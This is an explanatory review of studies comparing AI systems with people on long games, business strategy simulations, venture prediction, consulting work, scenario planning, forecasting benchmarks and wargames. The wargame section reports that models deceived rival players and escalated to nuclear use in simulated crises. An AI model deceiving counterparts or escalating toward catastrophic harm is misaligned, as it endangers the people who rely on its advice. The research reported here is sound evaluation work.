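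The other explanation is that models are poor at learning from experience and do well mainly where training has already taught them what to do. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarizes this argument by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues. They propose that a general game player should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, which they considered far beyond the systems of the time. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and could take notes, but as of July they showed little sign of improving. Anthropic's own test with the card game Slay the Spire was more encouraging, as saved notes improved Fable 5's results about three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's.

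Results on ARC-AGI-3 have since disproved the strongest version of this second argument, because several models can now learn the rules of a small new game in no more moves than people need. But people finish most of those games within minutes, and the same action always has the same effect. In a game that lasts tens of hours, a player must decide early what will matter later and find that information again after the original screens are gone. Fable 5 was about ten times slower than a person in the unfamiliar Pokémon game because it kept losing its way. That run predates GPT-6 and the other models that now score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap in long games may already be smaller. A direct test would have those models and first-time human players play the same new game to the end.

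## Business strategy and consulting work

Like a player in a long game, a manager who decides to build a factory must choose long before seeing the results. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes strategic decisions as commitments of resources that shape long-term performance, such as entering a new market. These decisions are hard because one choice changes the value of others, the commitments are difficult to reverse, feedback is slow and noisy, and there is often no clear precedent.

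These features also make strategy hard to test. Nobody can run the same company twice, once with a model in charge and once with a person, and a single success may be luck. Researchers have instead put models in charge of simulated companies, asked them to predict how real ventures would do, and had experts grade documents the models produced.

### The Back Bay Battery simulation

Allen and McDonald tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that many business schools use. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from supercapacitors, a newer technology. Each year the player enters 14 numbers: a sales forecast and a price for each technology, and research spending on five features of each, such as energy density or recharging time.

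Players can spend at most 3% of forecast revenue on research, which is never enough to fund everything. Around the fourth year, foreign competition pushes down sales of the established battery, and good management can only limit the decline. Supercapacitors need several years of concentrated investment before many customers want them, after which sales may grow very quickly. Ignoring them can bring high profits for a while but leaves the player with a shrinking company, while switching too early sacrifices the profits that pay for the research. Players in the simulation also lose their jobs if they miss their sales forecasts badly or lose money three years in a row.

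A program passed the information on the screen to the model as text and entered the model's decisions. Teaching material about the simulation is available online, so the program also changed the names. The company, Back Bay Battery, became "EnergyCo", and the supercapacitor became the "Quantum Storage Cell". The researchers tested the disguise by asking six models how to win. Four gave detailed advice for "Back Bay Battery" that matched the teaching material, and none gave useful advice for "EnergyCo". This is a fairly weak check, because a model that plays the simulation sees the whole situation and may recognize a familiar case without the name. The students in the comparison group also had some warning, since they were taking a course on how new technologies displace old ones.

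That group was 249 second-year MBA students at a leading US university, who played between 2018 and 2025. Only their first complete attempt counted, and they spent one to two hours on it, unsupervised. From 2023 onward, instructors told students not to use AI. Some may have used it anyway, but the comparison with the models is nearly the same whichever years are included.

### How the score is put together

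The simulation doesn't tell players whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth. Allen and McDonald combined three results into one score: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the final year. (They left the last amount out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice.) They first put each result on a scale from 0 to 1:

scaled result = (result − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

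The lowest and highest values come from all the runs in the comparison. The score is the average of the three scaled results, so a run that was best on all three would get 1.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the students. Several models from around early 2025 beat the student average, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, then o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, fell below that average, although they are stronger on most other tests. They tended to make high profits but invest little in the new technology. GPT-5, for example, stopped all research on it, citing the long wait and the poor fit with what customers currently wanted.

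OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on the same day, but only o4-mini beat the students, so release date alone does not explain the pattern.

An example with invented figures shows how much the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose that across all runs, total profit ranges from $0 to $200 million, total revenue from $500 million to $2.5 billion, and final-year revenue from the new technology from $0 to $500 million.

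| | Profit-focused run | Balanced run |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 180, scaled to 0.90 | 100, scaled to 0.50 |
| Total revenue | 900, scaled to 0.20 | 1,700, scaled to 0.60 |
| New-technology revenue | 25, scaled to 0.05 | 200, scaled to 0.40 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Score with 60% on profit, 20% on each of the others | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The balanced run wins with equal weights, but the profit-focused run wins once profit counts for more than about 48% of the score. Equal weights on these three results put two thirds of the score on sales and growth. The two revenue measures were also correlated in the models' runs (0.76), so the score partly counts the same thing twice. Scaling also makes a run's score depend on the other runs. If one exceptional run had earned 1,000 from the new technology, the balanced run's 200 would scale to 0.20 and its score would drop to 0.43.

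Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score is sensitive to its weights and advise reading it alongside the separate results. They also checked whether the newer models had simply taken profit to be the goal. When the instructions asked for the most revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the best smaller models had under the original instructions. The simulation also dismissed them earlier, which is a failure whatever weight profit gets. The weights therefore determine how badly these models did, but probably don't account for the whole problem.

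The ranking at the top is less certain. In an easier mode without dismissals, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini did noticeably worse. Much of o3-mini's success in the harder mode came from cautious pricing that kept it from being dismissed, rather than from bold investment in the new technology. The study's newest models date from December 2025, so it does not show whether the leading models of late 2026 still favor short-term profit.

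### Predicting which ventures will raise money

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used real ventures instead of a simulation. Models and people made their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. In the fall of 2025, the researchers selected 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a site where the public helps pay for new products. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected the predictions within three days and put them in a public archive before the fundraising closed.

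GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each of the 30 projects, leaving out its name and the money it had raised so far. Models and people read the same summaries. For each pair of projects, a model wrote a short analysis and chose the one it expected to raise more. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, which made 870 comparisons. Each project's predicted rank was based on its number of wins, out of a possible 58.

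The researchers compared the predicted and actual rankings by their rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of projects, and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect prediction gives 1, and a random one gives about 0. For 30 projects, the formula also yields a typical error in places, the square root of the average d²:

| Who predicted | Rank correlation | Typical error in places | Pairs in the right order |
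|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6.2 | 79% |
| Best of three investors | 0.45 | 9.1 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 11.0 | 56% |
| Weakest of the investors | 0.04 | 12.0 | 52% |
| Random order | 0 | 12.2 | 50% |

(The paper also puts the best investor at roughly 60% of pairs, but 67% fits the correlation better.)

With only 30 projects, these numbers are uncertain. Gemini's lead over the managers is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor falls just short of significance (p = 0.063). Testing some 20 models also makes a high top score more likely by chance, so the average is more informative. Across 19 models it was 0.51, slightly above the best investor. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 other projects and no human participants. They found somewhat lower correlations, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5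 models were again among the strongest.

The human groups were not especially strong. Each manager received $7.50, plus a chance of a bonus, to judge three pairs of projects, so the managers' combined ranking draws on hundreds of people who each saw six projects. The three "investors" were MBA students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital. Each received $400 to rank all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using technology. They knew more about investing than the managers, but beating them is a much lower standard than beating a leading venture capitalist. The written summaries also left out the pictures, which could have helped people judge a consumer product.

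The managers did much better when measured by how much money their top picks raised. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks and about 19% for random picks. Several models did about as well as the managers. Individual projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and one raised more than a third of all the money, so this result depends heavily on who spotted a few big successes.

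Funds raised are also an imperfect measure of a good venture. They reflect how many people were willing to pay for the product during a campaign of a few weeks, and how much. A company can raise a large sum and then fail to deliver, and an expensive product can raise more than a cheap one even with fewer buyers. The task involved only prediction, whereas a manager who backs a project usually has to make it work afterward.

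Averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's 0.74 alone. People who discuss a case with a model might do better than this simple average.

### Business plans and a simulated car company

Earlier research judged models' work by investors' opinions rather than actual outcomes. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European startup accelerator, a program that funds and advises new companies. GPT-3.5 received each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan. The researchers corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans, then showed 250 people with investment experience one version of each plan.

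These readers did not know which plans were the model's, and they rated its versions 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, a small difference. It came entirely from the five plans that the accelerator had rejected, where the model's versions scored 0.29 higher. There was no difference for the five it had accepted. GPT-3.5 could thus raise the ratings of weak plans but not good ones, and nobody tried to build these companies to see whether the higher-rated plans would work better.

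The researchers also had the model score 138 plans from a startup competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the average scores of the judges, who were venture capitalists and other investors. Individual judges' scores matched each other less closely than the model's scores matched the judges' average. This does not show that the model is a better judge, because averaging removes some of each person's quirks, and the model's score was also an average of three attempts. Agreement with investors is also weak evidence of foresight if investors predict poorly, as those in the Kickstarter test did.

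In another experiment, from February to July 2024, GPT-4o and 344 people ran simulated car companies. The people were students from Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. The simulation modeled the American car market with real data and offered over 500,000 combinations of decisions per round. Players tried to raise their company's market value and avoid dismissal by a simulated board.

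In the simulation, GPT-4o beat the two best students and the two best managers on almost every measure. It designed appealing products, controlled costs and pushed hard for growth and profit. But after shocks such as the Covid-19 slump were introduced, the board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed any of the students. The best students had grown more carefully and stayed more flexible.

The managers made the same mistake as the model and lost their jobs sooner than the students, so the result is poor evidence that people in general handle shocks better than AI. One of the researchers also founded the company that designed the simulation, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). GPT-4o did not always focus on short-term gains, since it beat the student average in Back Bay Battery, where a player has to give up some profit for later growth.

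### Consulting tasks

Consultants spend much of their time on smaller tasks that feed into a strategy, such as analyzing a market or writing a recommendation. In 2023, researchers gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Allen and McDonald report that when tasks suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of them, worked over 25% faster, and produced work of more than 40% higher quality.

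The researchers also chose one business case that they expected to be beyond GPT-4, in which consultants had to combine messy information about a particular company. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation than those without it. Graders still rated their written recommendations more highly, so a client who judged them by the writing would have been misled. The experiment compared people with and without a model, so it does not show how well GPT-4 would have done alone. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

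*Strategy Science* published further tests in a 2026 special issue on AI. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes one in which people and eight models looked for past cases that could help with a new business problem. People missed many useful comparisons but rarely chose a misleading one, while the models found nearly all the useful ones along with many that only looked relevant. The models' lists are therefore better only for someone who can tell which cases to discard.

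Another study in the issue found that people who used a language model considered more aspects of a problem but in less depth, and their predictions did not improve. This fits the Kickstarter result, where combining the best model's ranking with a person's made it less accurate.

### Grading finished work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on finished professional work, including reports, spreadsheets and presentations. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. According to Epoch AI, a specialist sees the task and two unlabeled results, one from a model and one from a human expert, and ranks them, which gives the model a win, tie or loss.

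Some published GDPval figures count only wins, and others count wins plus ties. A model that wins 40 of 100 comparisons with experts, ties 20 and loses 40 is as good as the experts, but it scores 40% by the first method and 60% by the second. When GDPval came out in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, so graders still preferred the expert's work slightly more than half the time. A later model won or tied about 74% of the time. Even if a fifth of its comparisons were ties, it would have won about 54% and lost about 26%.

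More recent scores mostly compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Opus 5.5 to the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time, but to either of the next two only about 51% of the time. The scale includes no human professionals, so it can't be used to measure how far the leading models are ahead of experts.

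GDPval describes each task fully in advance and grades a single result. Much of the work in a consulting project is finding out what the client needs, getting the data and changing the plan when the client objects. A model can beat experts at writing the final report without being able to do the rest of the project.

The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test in one respect, because it uses complete freelance projects that clients paid for. Its score is the share of projects on which the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

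That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, but professionals still did better on most of the projects. The projects include design, architecture and video work as well as data analysis, so the index is a better measure of paid computer work in general than of consulting. It also doesn't show how serious the failures are, which could range from a small error that a client might fix in an hour to a wrong assumption that may make a whole report worthless.

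### Can a model form a new theory?

Some strategy scholars think that none of these results address what matters most in strategy. They believe that the best strategies rest on a new theory of cause and effect that most people do not yet believe, and that a system trained on existing text cannot produce one. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the dispute in a series of short essays in *Strategy Science*.

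Teppo Felin makes the most direct case against AI. He imagines a language model trained in 1633 on all the scientific writing of the time. If someone asked it about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would repeat the accepted view that he was wrong. Felin argues that today's models have the same limit because they recombine what people have already written. Ideas can be combined in far more ways than anyone could try, and almost all of the combinations are useless. A strategist can use a theory to work out which ones are worth trying, while a model relies on which ideas have appeared together before.

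He also cites a study of venture capitalists who adopted predictive software. They became more likely to invest in companies that resembled past successes, and less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, very large successes. This is evidence that prediction from past data can steer investors away from novelty, but the software may not have been a language model that could reason about a particular company.

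McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, explains how such a limit could arise. A language model gives high probability to word sequences that are common in its training text, and the usual methods for choosing its next word discard the least likely options. Its answers therefore tend toward the center of what people have said on a subject. McBride thinks this makes models excellent at summarizing a field or applying a known framework, but unable to produce strategic breakthroughs.

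The argument is less convincing for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can favor a line of thought that was rare in the training text. A new idea can also consist entirely of common words. In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only restate what others have written.

Karim Lakhani questions the standard that critics apply to AI. He argues that most human innovation also recombines existing knowledge, as when the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier work and failure. He adds that executives rarely reason from a pure causal theory, so AI should be compared with fallible experts. In one study he cites, experienced dentists missed 49% of cavities.

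Some of the disagreement is about which qualities of an idea matter. Lakhani cites research by Boussioux and colleagues in which people working with AI produced more valuable and practical business ideas than a human crowd. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman cites the same research for its finding that the AI ideas were less novel. Value and practicality probably matter more to a company that wants to improve its delivery service, and novelty to one looking for a business that nobody else has thought of.

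Hullman expects models to speed up many steps of strategy work, such as generating options and simulating scenarios, but thinks people must keep checking the work. A company often works out what it wants while developing a strategy, so it cannot hand over a fixed goal at the start. The sociologist James Evans adds that a strategy benefits from disagreement within the company, which a single confident recommendation may suppress.

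Felipe Csaszar, who worked on the Kickstarter and business plan studies, believes AI can do strategy if researchers find ways to check the results. He imagines a system in which one model might propose plans, another criticize them, and others simulate customers and competitors, rather than a chief executive asking a chatbot for the next move. The system would search through far more options than a human team could. Chess programs similarly make up for rough judgments of each position by examining a huge number of them.

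The need to check results is similar to Felin's point about useless combinations. If one in every thousand plans from a model were both new and good, ten thousand plans would contain about ten good ones, but someone would have to find them. A proof checker can do that in mathematics, but in business the only certain test of a new plan may be to spend years carrying it out. Judges who rely on past successes may reject exactly the plans that Felin values most.

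The Kickstarter test shows that models can judge some new ventures better than the people they were compared with. But most crowdfunded products belong to familiar types, so the test does not settle the dispute about breakthroughs. A harder test would include only ventures on which experts strongly disagree and measure the results after several years. Felin cites research suggesting that disagreement among judges is a sign of a promising startup.

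Companies may not wait for an answer. In their introduction to the special issue, Csaszar and colleagues argue that managers will hand decisions to AI first where they can measure the results, limit the damage from mistakes, state the goal clearly and hold someone responsible. A system that adjusts prices every day within fixed limits can meet all four conditions, even without a theory of why customers buy. A merger usually fails at least the first two, because mergers are rare and hard to undo, and it may take years to learn whether one was a good idea.

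## Scenario planning, forecasting and wargames

Companies use scenario planning to think through what might go wrong with decisions they can't test in advance, such as mergers. Managers write several possible futures and prepare for each, instead of relying on one forecast. The oil company Shell made the method well known in the early 1970s. Its planners imagined futures in which oil-producing states restricted supply, and others in which growth continued without a crisis. When the oil embargo of 1973 began, Shell's managers had already worked through a disruption of that kind.

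*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) explains the steps of scenario planning with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise. The planners first choose the drivers, the uncertainties that separate one future from another. Here the drivers are whether the oil producers act together and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, which gives four combinations. The planners then write a story for each of the most useful combinations. In one story, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the producers respond with an embargo. In another, the producers quarrel, the region stays at peace and the economy grows. The company then decides how it would respond to each story.

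A good set of scenarios meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** each scenario could happen, even if it is unlikely.
- **Consistent:** its parts fit together. For example, a joint embargo cannot continue after the producers have split.
- **Relevant:** it affects the decision at hand. A war that left oil buyers untouched would not help Shell.
- **Challenging:** it contradicts what the organization expects.
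- **Differentiated:** the scenarios differ in structure, and are not variations on one story.

None of these criteria requires a scenario to come true. Only one future happens, so most scenarios in a good set never occur, though preparing for them may still have been sensible. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) similarly distinguishes prediction, which means estimating how a system will develop, from foresight, which means exploring a range of outcomes and judging which are desirable. Researchers therefore can't mark scenarios right or wrong, but they can count them or ask people to rate them.

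### Agents and people on the Futures Wheel

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on the Futures Wheel. Participants start with a new product or event, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same about each answer, usually for three rounds. A "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, for example, might lead to family disputes over who controls it, then to lawsuits, and finally to overloaded courts.

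The researchers ran the method 30 times for each of four AI products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a griefbot and a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying. Every run used six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, with attitudes to AI ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic. Language models then separated the risks from the benefits and removed duplicates. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople went through the same rounds individually, and 36 of the 84 could ask an AI system for suggestions.

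The agents' final lists had 25 to 32 risks per product. Without AI help, the experts found 7 to 17 and the laypeople 14 to 20. Outside experts then judged whether each risk was "systemic", meaning that it could spread widely through society. They classified 103 of the agents' 110 risks as systemic, compared with 12% of the human experts' risks for the griefbot and all of their risks for the assisted-dying app. Raters generally considered the people's risks less original than the agents', but more likely and more severe.

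These figures probably overstate the difference in systemic risks. 170 experts rated the agents' risks and a different group of 120 rated the people's, so some of the gap may come from differences between the raters. The agents' instructions also included a definition of a systemic consequence, and the raters saw a definition of systemic risk on every card. An agent could fit the definition by adding a phrase such as "worldwide" to an ordinary problem. Seven senior specialists, who rated both kinds of risk, accepted only about 75% of the agents' risks as systemic. They rejected some for applying to any AI product and others because the product could not plausibly cause them.

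The specialists also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and nobody would pass it on to a school or the police. Another was electronic waste; the agents had listed no environmental risks. The specialists still found the agents' lists broad and useful as a starting point. The study supports using AI to generate possibilities, but it doesn't show that agents are better than experts at judging which risks matter.

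### More options in a workshop

Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, tested AI in a more typical business setting. Thirty-two managers from three Taiwanese companies took part in four-hour scenario workshops. Managers from one company used whiteboards and sticky notes, while those from the other two had an assistant built on Google's Gemini.

| Output per workshop | Without AI (one workshop) | With AI (average of two) |
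|---|---|---|
| Outside forces identified | 14 | 25.5 |
| Scenarios written | 3 | 3 |
| Possible responses | 7 | 12.5 |

The managers with AI also rated the process as more efficient. However, the three workshops took place at three different companies, so differences between the companies could explain the extra ideas as easily as the AI could. Neither increase was statistically significant at the 5% level, and nobody tested whether the extra ideas were good.

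The number of scenarios may matter less now that AI makes them easy to produce. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, the business professor George Shinkle says a 20-minute conversation with AI can replace the start of a two-day meeting. He describes a manufacturer whose executives invested in local suppliers after AI rewrote a bland supply-chain scenario to include a year-long blockade. The new scenario was clearly challenging, but that doesn't show whether the investment was wise.

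### Polyscene

Polyscene, from autumn 2026, generates scenarios with automated planning instead of a language model. An analyst lists the actors, their goals, and the conditions under which each event can happen. A program then searches for every outcome that a short chain of events can reach and returns one story for each.

Abdelwahed and colleagues turned the five criteria into rules that the program can check. To be plausible, for instance, an action must serve its actor's aims, answer another actor's move or prepare for a later action that does either. To be relevant, a story must change something the organization cares about. In the simplified Shell exercise, up to three events can form 14 sequences, including the empty one. Only two of these satisfy the rules: the embargo story and the growth story.

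The researchers then set the program's starting point to January 1, 2021, using news and shipping data from before that date. They allowed up to five events per story and compared the outcomes with what happened over the next five years.

| Topic | In the scenarios, and happened | In the scenarios, but did not happen | Happened, but missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars among six countries | Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel, Iran–US | Iran–Ukraine, Russia–US | Russia–Ukraine war at the same time as either of the other two |
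| Suez Canal | Container ships diverted from December 2023 | Canal closed without diversions | European factories stopped in January 2024 |
| Panama Canal | One shipping service diverted in 2024 | Two closure outcomes | Cargo moved by rail |
| Port of Baltimore | Port closed and ships diverted in 2024 | Two other outcomes | None reported |
| Strait of Hormuz | None | All three outcomes | None reported |

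The Suez scenarios also included the week-long blockage of March 2021, but the researchers did not count it because they had used that event to set the program's thresholds.

The six countries form 15 pairs, and the program put five of them at war, including all three that fought. Five pairs chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of including all three. But the researchers built the model after the wars had begun, and they chose which countries to include. Knowing what happened can influence such choices even without deliberate fitting.

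The program also did better on outcomes than on causes. In its Iran–US scenario, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites and Iran then retaliated. In its Suez scenario, ships divert because the canal is blocked, but the real cause was attacks on ships in the Red Sea. A company that prepared for the wrong cause might watch for the wrong warning signs. The program can only use events that the analyst supplies, which is why the Panama scenarios have no railway. A fairer test would generate scenarios from today's situation and wait to see what happens, but even that would only check whether one of the scenarios matched the actual future, which scenario planning does not promise.

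### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting does have an answer key. A forecaster gives the probability of a clearly defined event, such as a central bank cutting interest rates by a certain date, and later everyone can see whether it happened. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average the score over many questions, and a lower average is better.

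| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Saying 90% gives an expected score of 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the probability they believe.

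A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Anyone can score close to zero, which is a perfect score, by predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow. To compare forecasters fairly, researchers have to give them the same questions or adjust for difficulty.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a set of 1,000 questions that a program generates and regularly replaces. All concern future events, so the test is prospective, like the Kickstarter one. The questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their probability.

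When an AI system forecasts past events, its searches may turn up pages written afterwards, a problem that prospective tests avoid. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that was indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, but the questions had already been settled, and about 1.65% of the system's search results contained later information.

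The first ForecastBench comparison, in 2024, used 200 questions. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121, where lower is better. The best language model scored 0.136, or 0.122 when given a crowd's forecast, so it did about as well as the public only when it had that forecast.

Models soon passed the public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The paper reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones because the institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts them for difficulty. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the adjustment is needed because new models and the original superforecasters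 may have no questions in common.

In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out anything irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning to produce the final probability.

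Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms. As recently as the spring, superforecasters had led on those questions, scoring about 0.039 to the best AI system's 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

### Is the comparison with superforecasters fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone with little chance to update. They normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters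 for the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench forecasters with those prices and found that none clearly beat them after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, since a few among hundreds will beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. This weakens the claim that either the AI system or the superforecasters showed independent judgment on these questions.

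### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that collect new human forecasts each season, so bots are not compared with an old baseline. Developers enter the bots, most of which are language models with software that helps them do research. Ten paid "Pro Forecasters", chosen for their forecasting records, answer some of the same questions. From the first tournament in 2024, Metaculus compared only forecasts made before the site showed the crowd's prediction, so that bots could not copy it. Bots may still find prediction-market prices for similar questions on other sites.

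*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the Pros. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
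| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though one season may not be enough to detect a modest difference between the two teams. The top four individual forecasters were all Pros. The team result applies only to the best AI systems, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Bots also compete against people in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone and has about fifty questions per season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people finished first and second in the spring of 2026 and a bot finished third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the exact order.

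ForecastBench and Metaculus provide good evidence that the best AI systems have reached expert level on short-term questions with clear answers. The humans they were compared with, superforecasters and Pros, are among the most accurate forecasters available. Most of the leading systems are specialized, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind them.

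AI forecasts are also much cheaper. In one demonstration, a system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It cited 212 sources and answered 7%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is not evidence that either is right, and nobody can score either forecast until 2040.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

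Scenario planners often need a conditional forecast, such as how likely a factory is to stop if a canal closes. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help with a decision. Suppose a company usually cuts prices when demand is already falling. A forecaster could correctly predict low sales after a price cut, even though the cut itself raises sales. The company needs to know how the cut would change sales, but it can observe sales only with the cut or without it, not both.

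Researchers at the institute are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what the decision caused. A game is much easier to predict than the real world, but the researchers hope to learn how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary forecasts to causal ones.

### Wargames

In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders or advisers in an invented crisis. Governments use wargames to explore how people might act under pressure. Researchers have tested whether language models make the same choices as experts in these games.

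In the 2024 study *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and language models simulated teams facing the same crisis. The experts and the models broadly agreed on the overall response but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

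The results also depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it decided for the whole team at once or first wrote a discussion among the players. These discussions were poor and unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, which makes it a poor substitute for a team of people, even if its average choices look similar.

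Newer models reason more carefully about their opponents but still escalate. In 2026 Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. They were willing to use nuclear weapons, and none chose to give in or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. No human experts played the same crises, so the study can't show whether people would have escalated less.

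Agreeing with experts in a wargame would not be enough to show that a model is skilled, because nobody knows which response to an invented crisis would have prevented a war. If most experts choose a blockade and a model does too, they may all be wrong. In Diplomacy, by contrast, the final board shows who won. Wargames can reveal a model's tendencies, which a government should know before asking it for advice, but they don't yet support a claim that AI makes crisis decisions at expert level.

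## How long tests last before AI reaches human level

One simple measure of the speed of AI progress is the time between a test's release and the first AI score that matches or beats its human baseline. A well-known chart of these intervals has helped spread the idea that AI masters each new test faster than the last. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* updated the chart in 2023.

The table below gives the dates for 14 tests. Exams and contests existed long before AI systems could attempt them, so for these the time is counted from the first well-documented AI attempt.

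| Test | Released | Human baseline | First reached | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image recognition) | June 2009 | One trained person | February 2015 | 68 |
| Atari, all 57 games | July 2012 | Games tester with two hours' practice per game | March 2020 | 92 |
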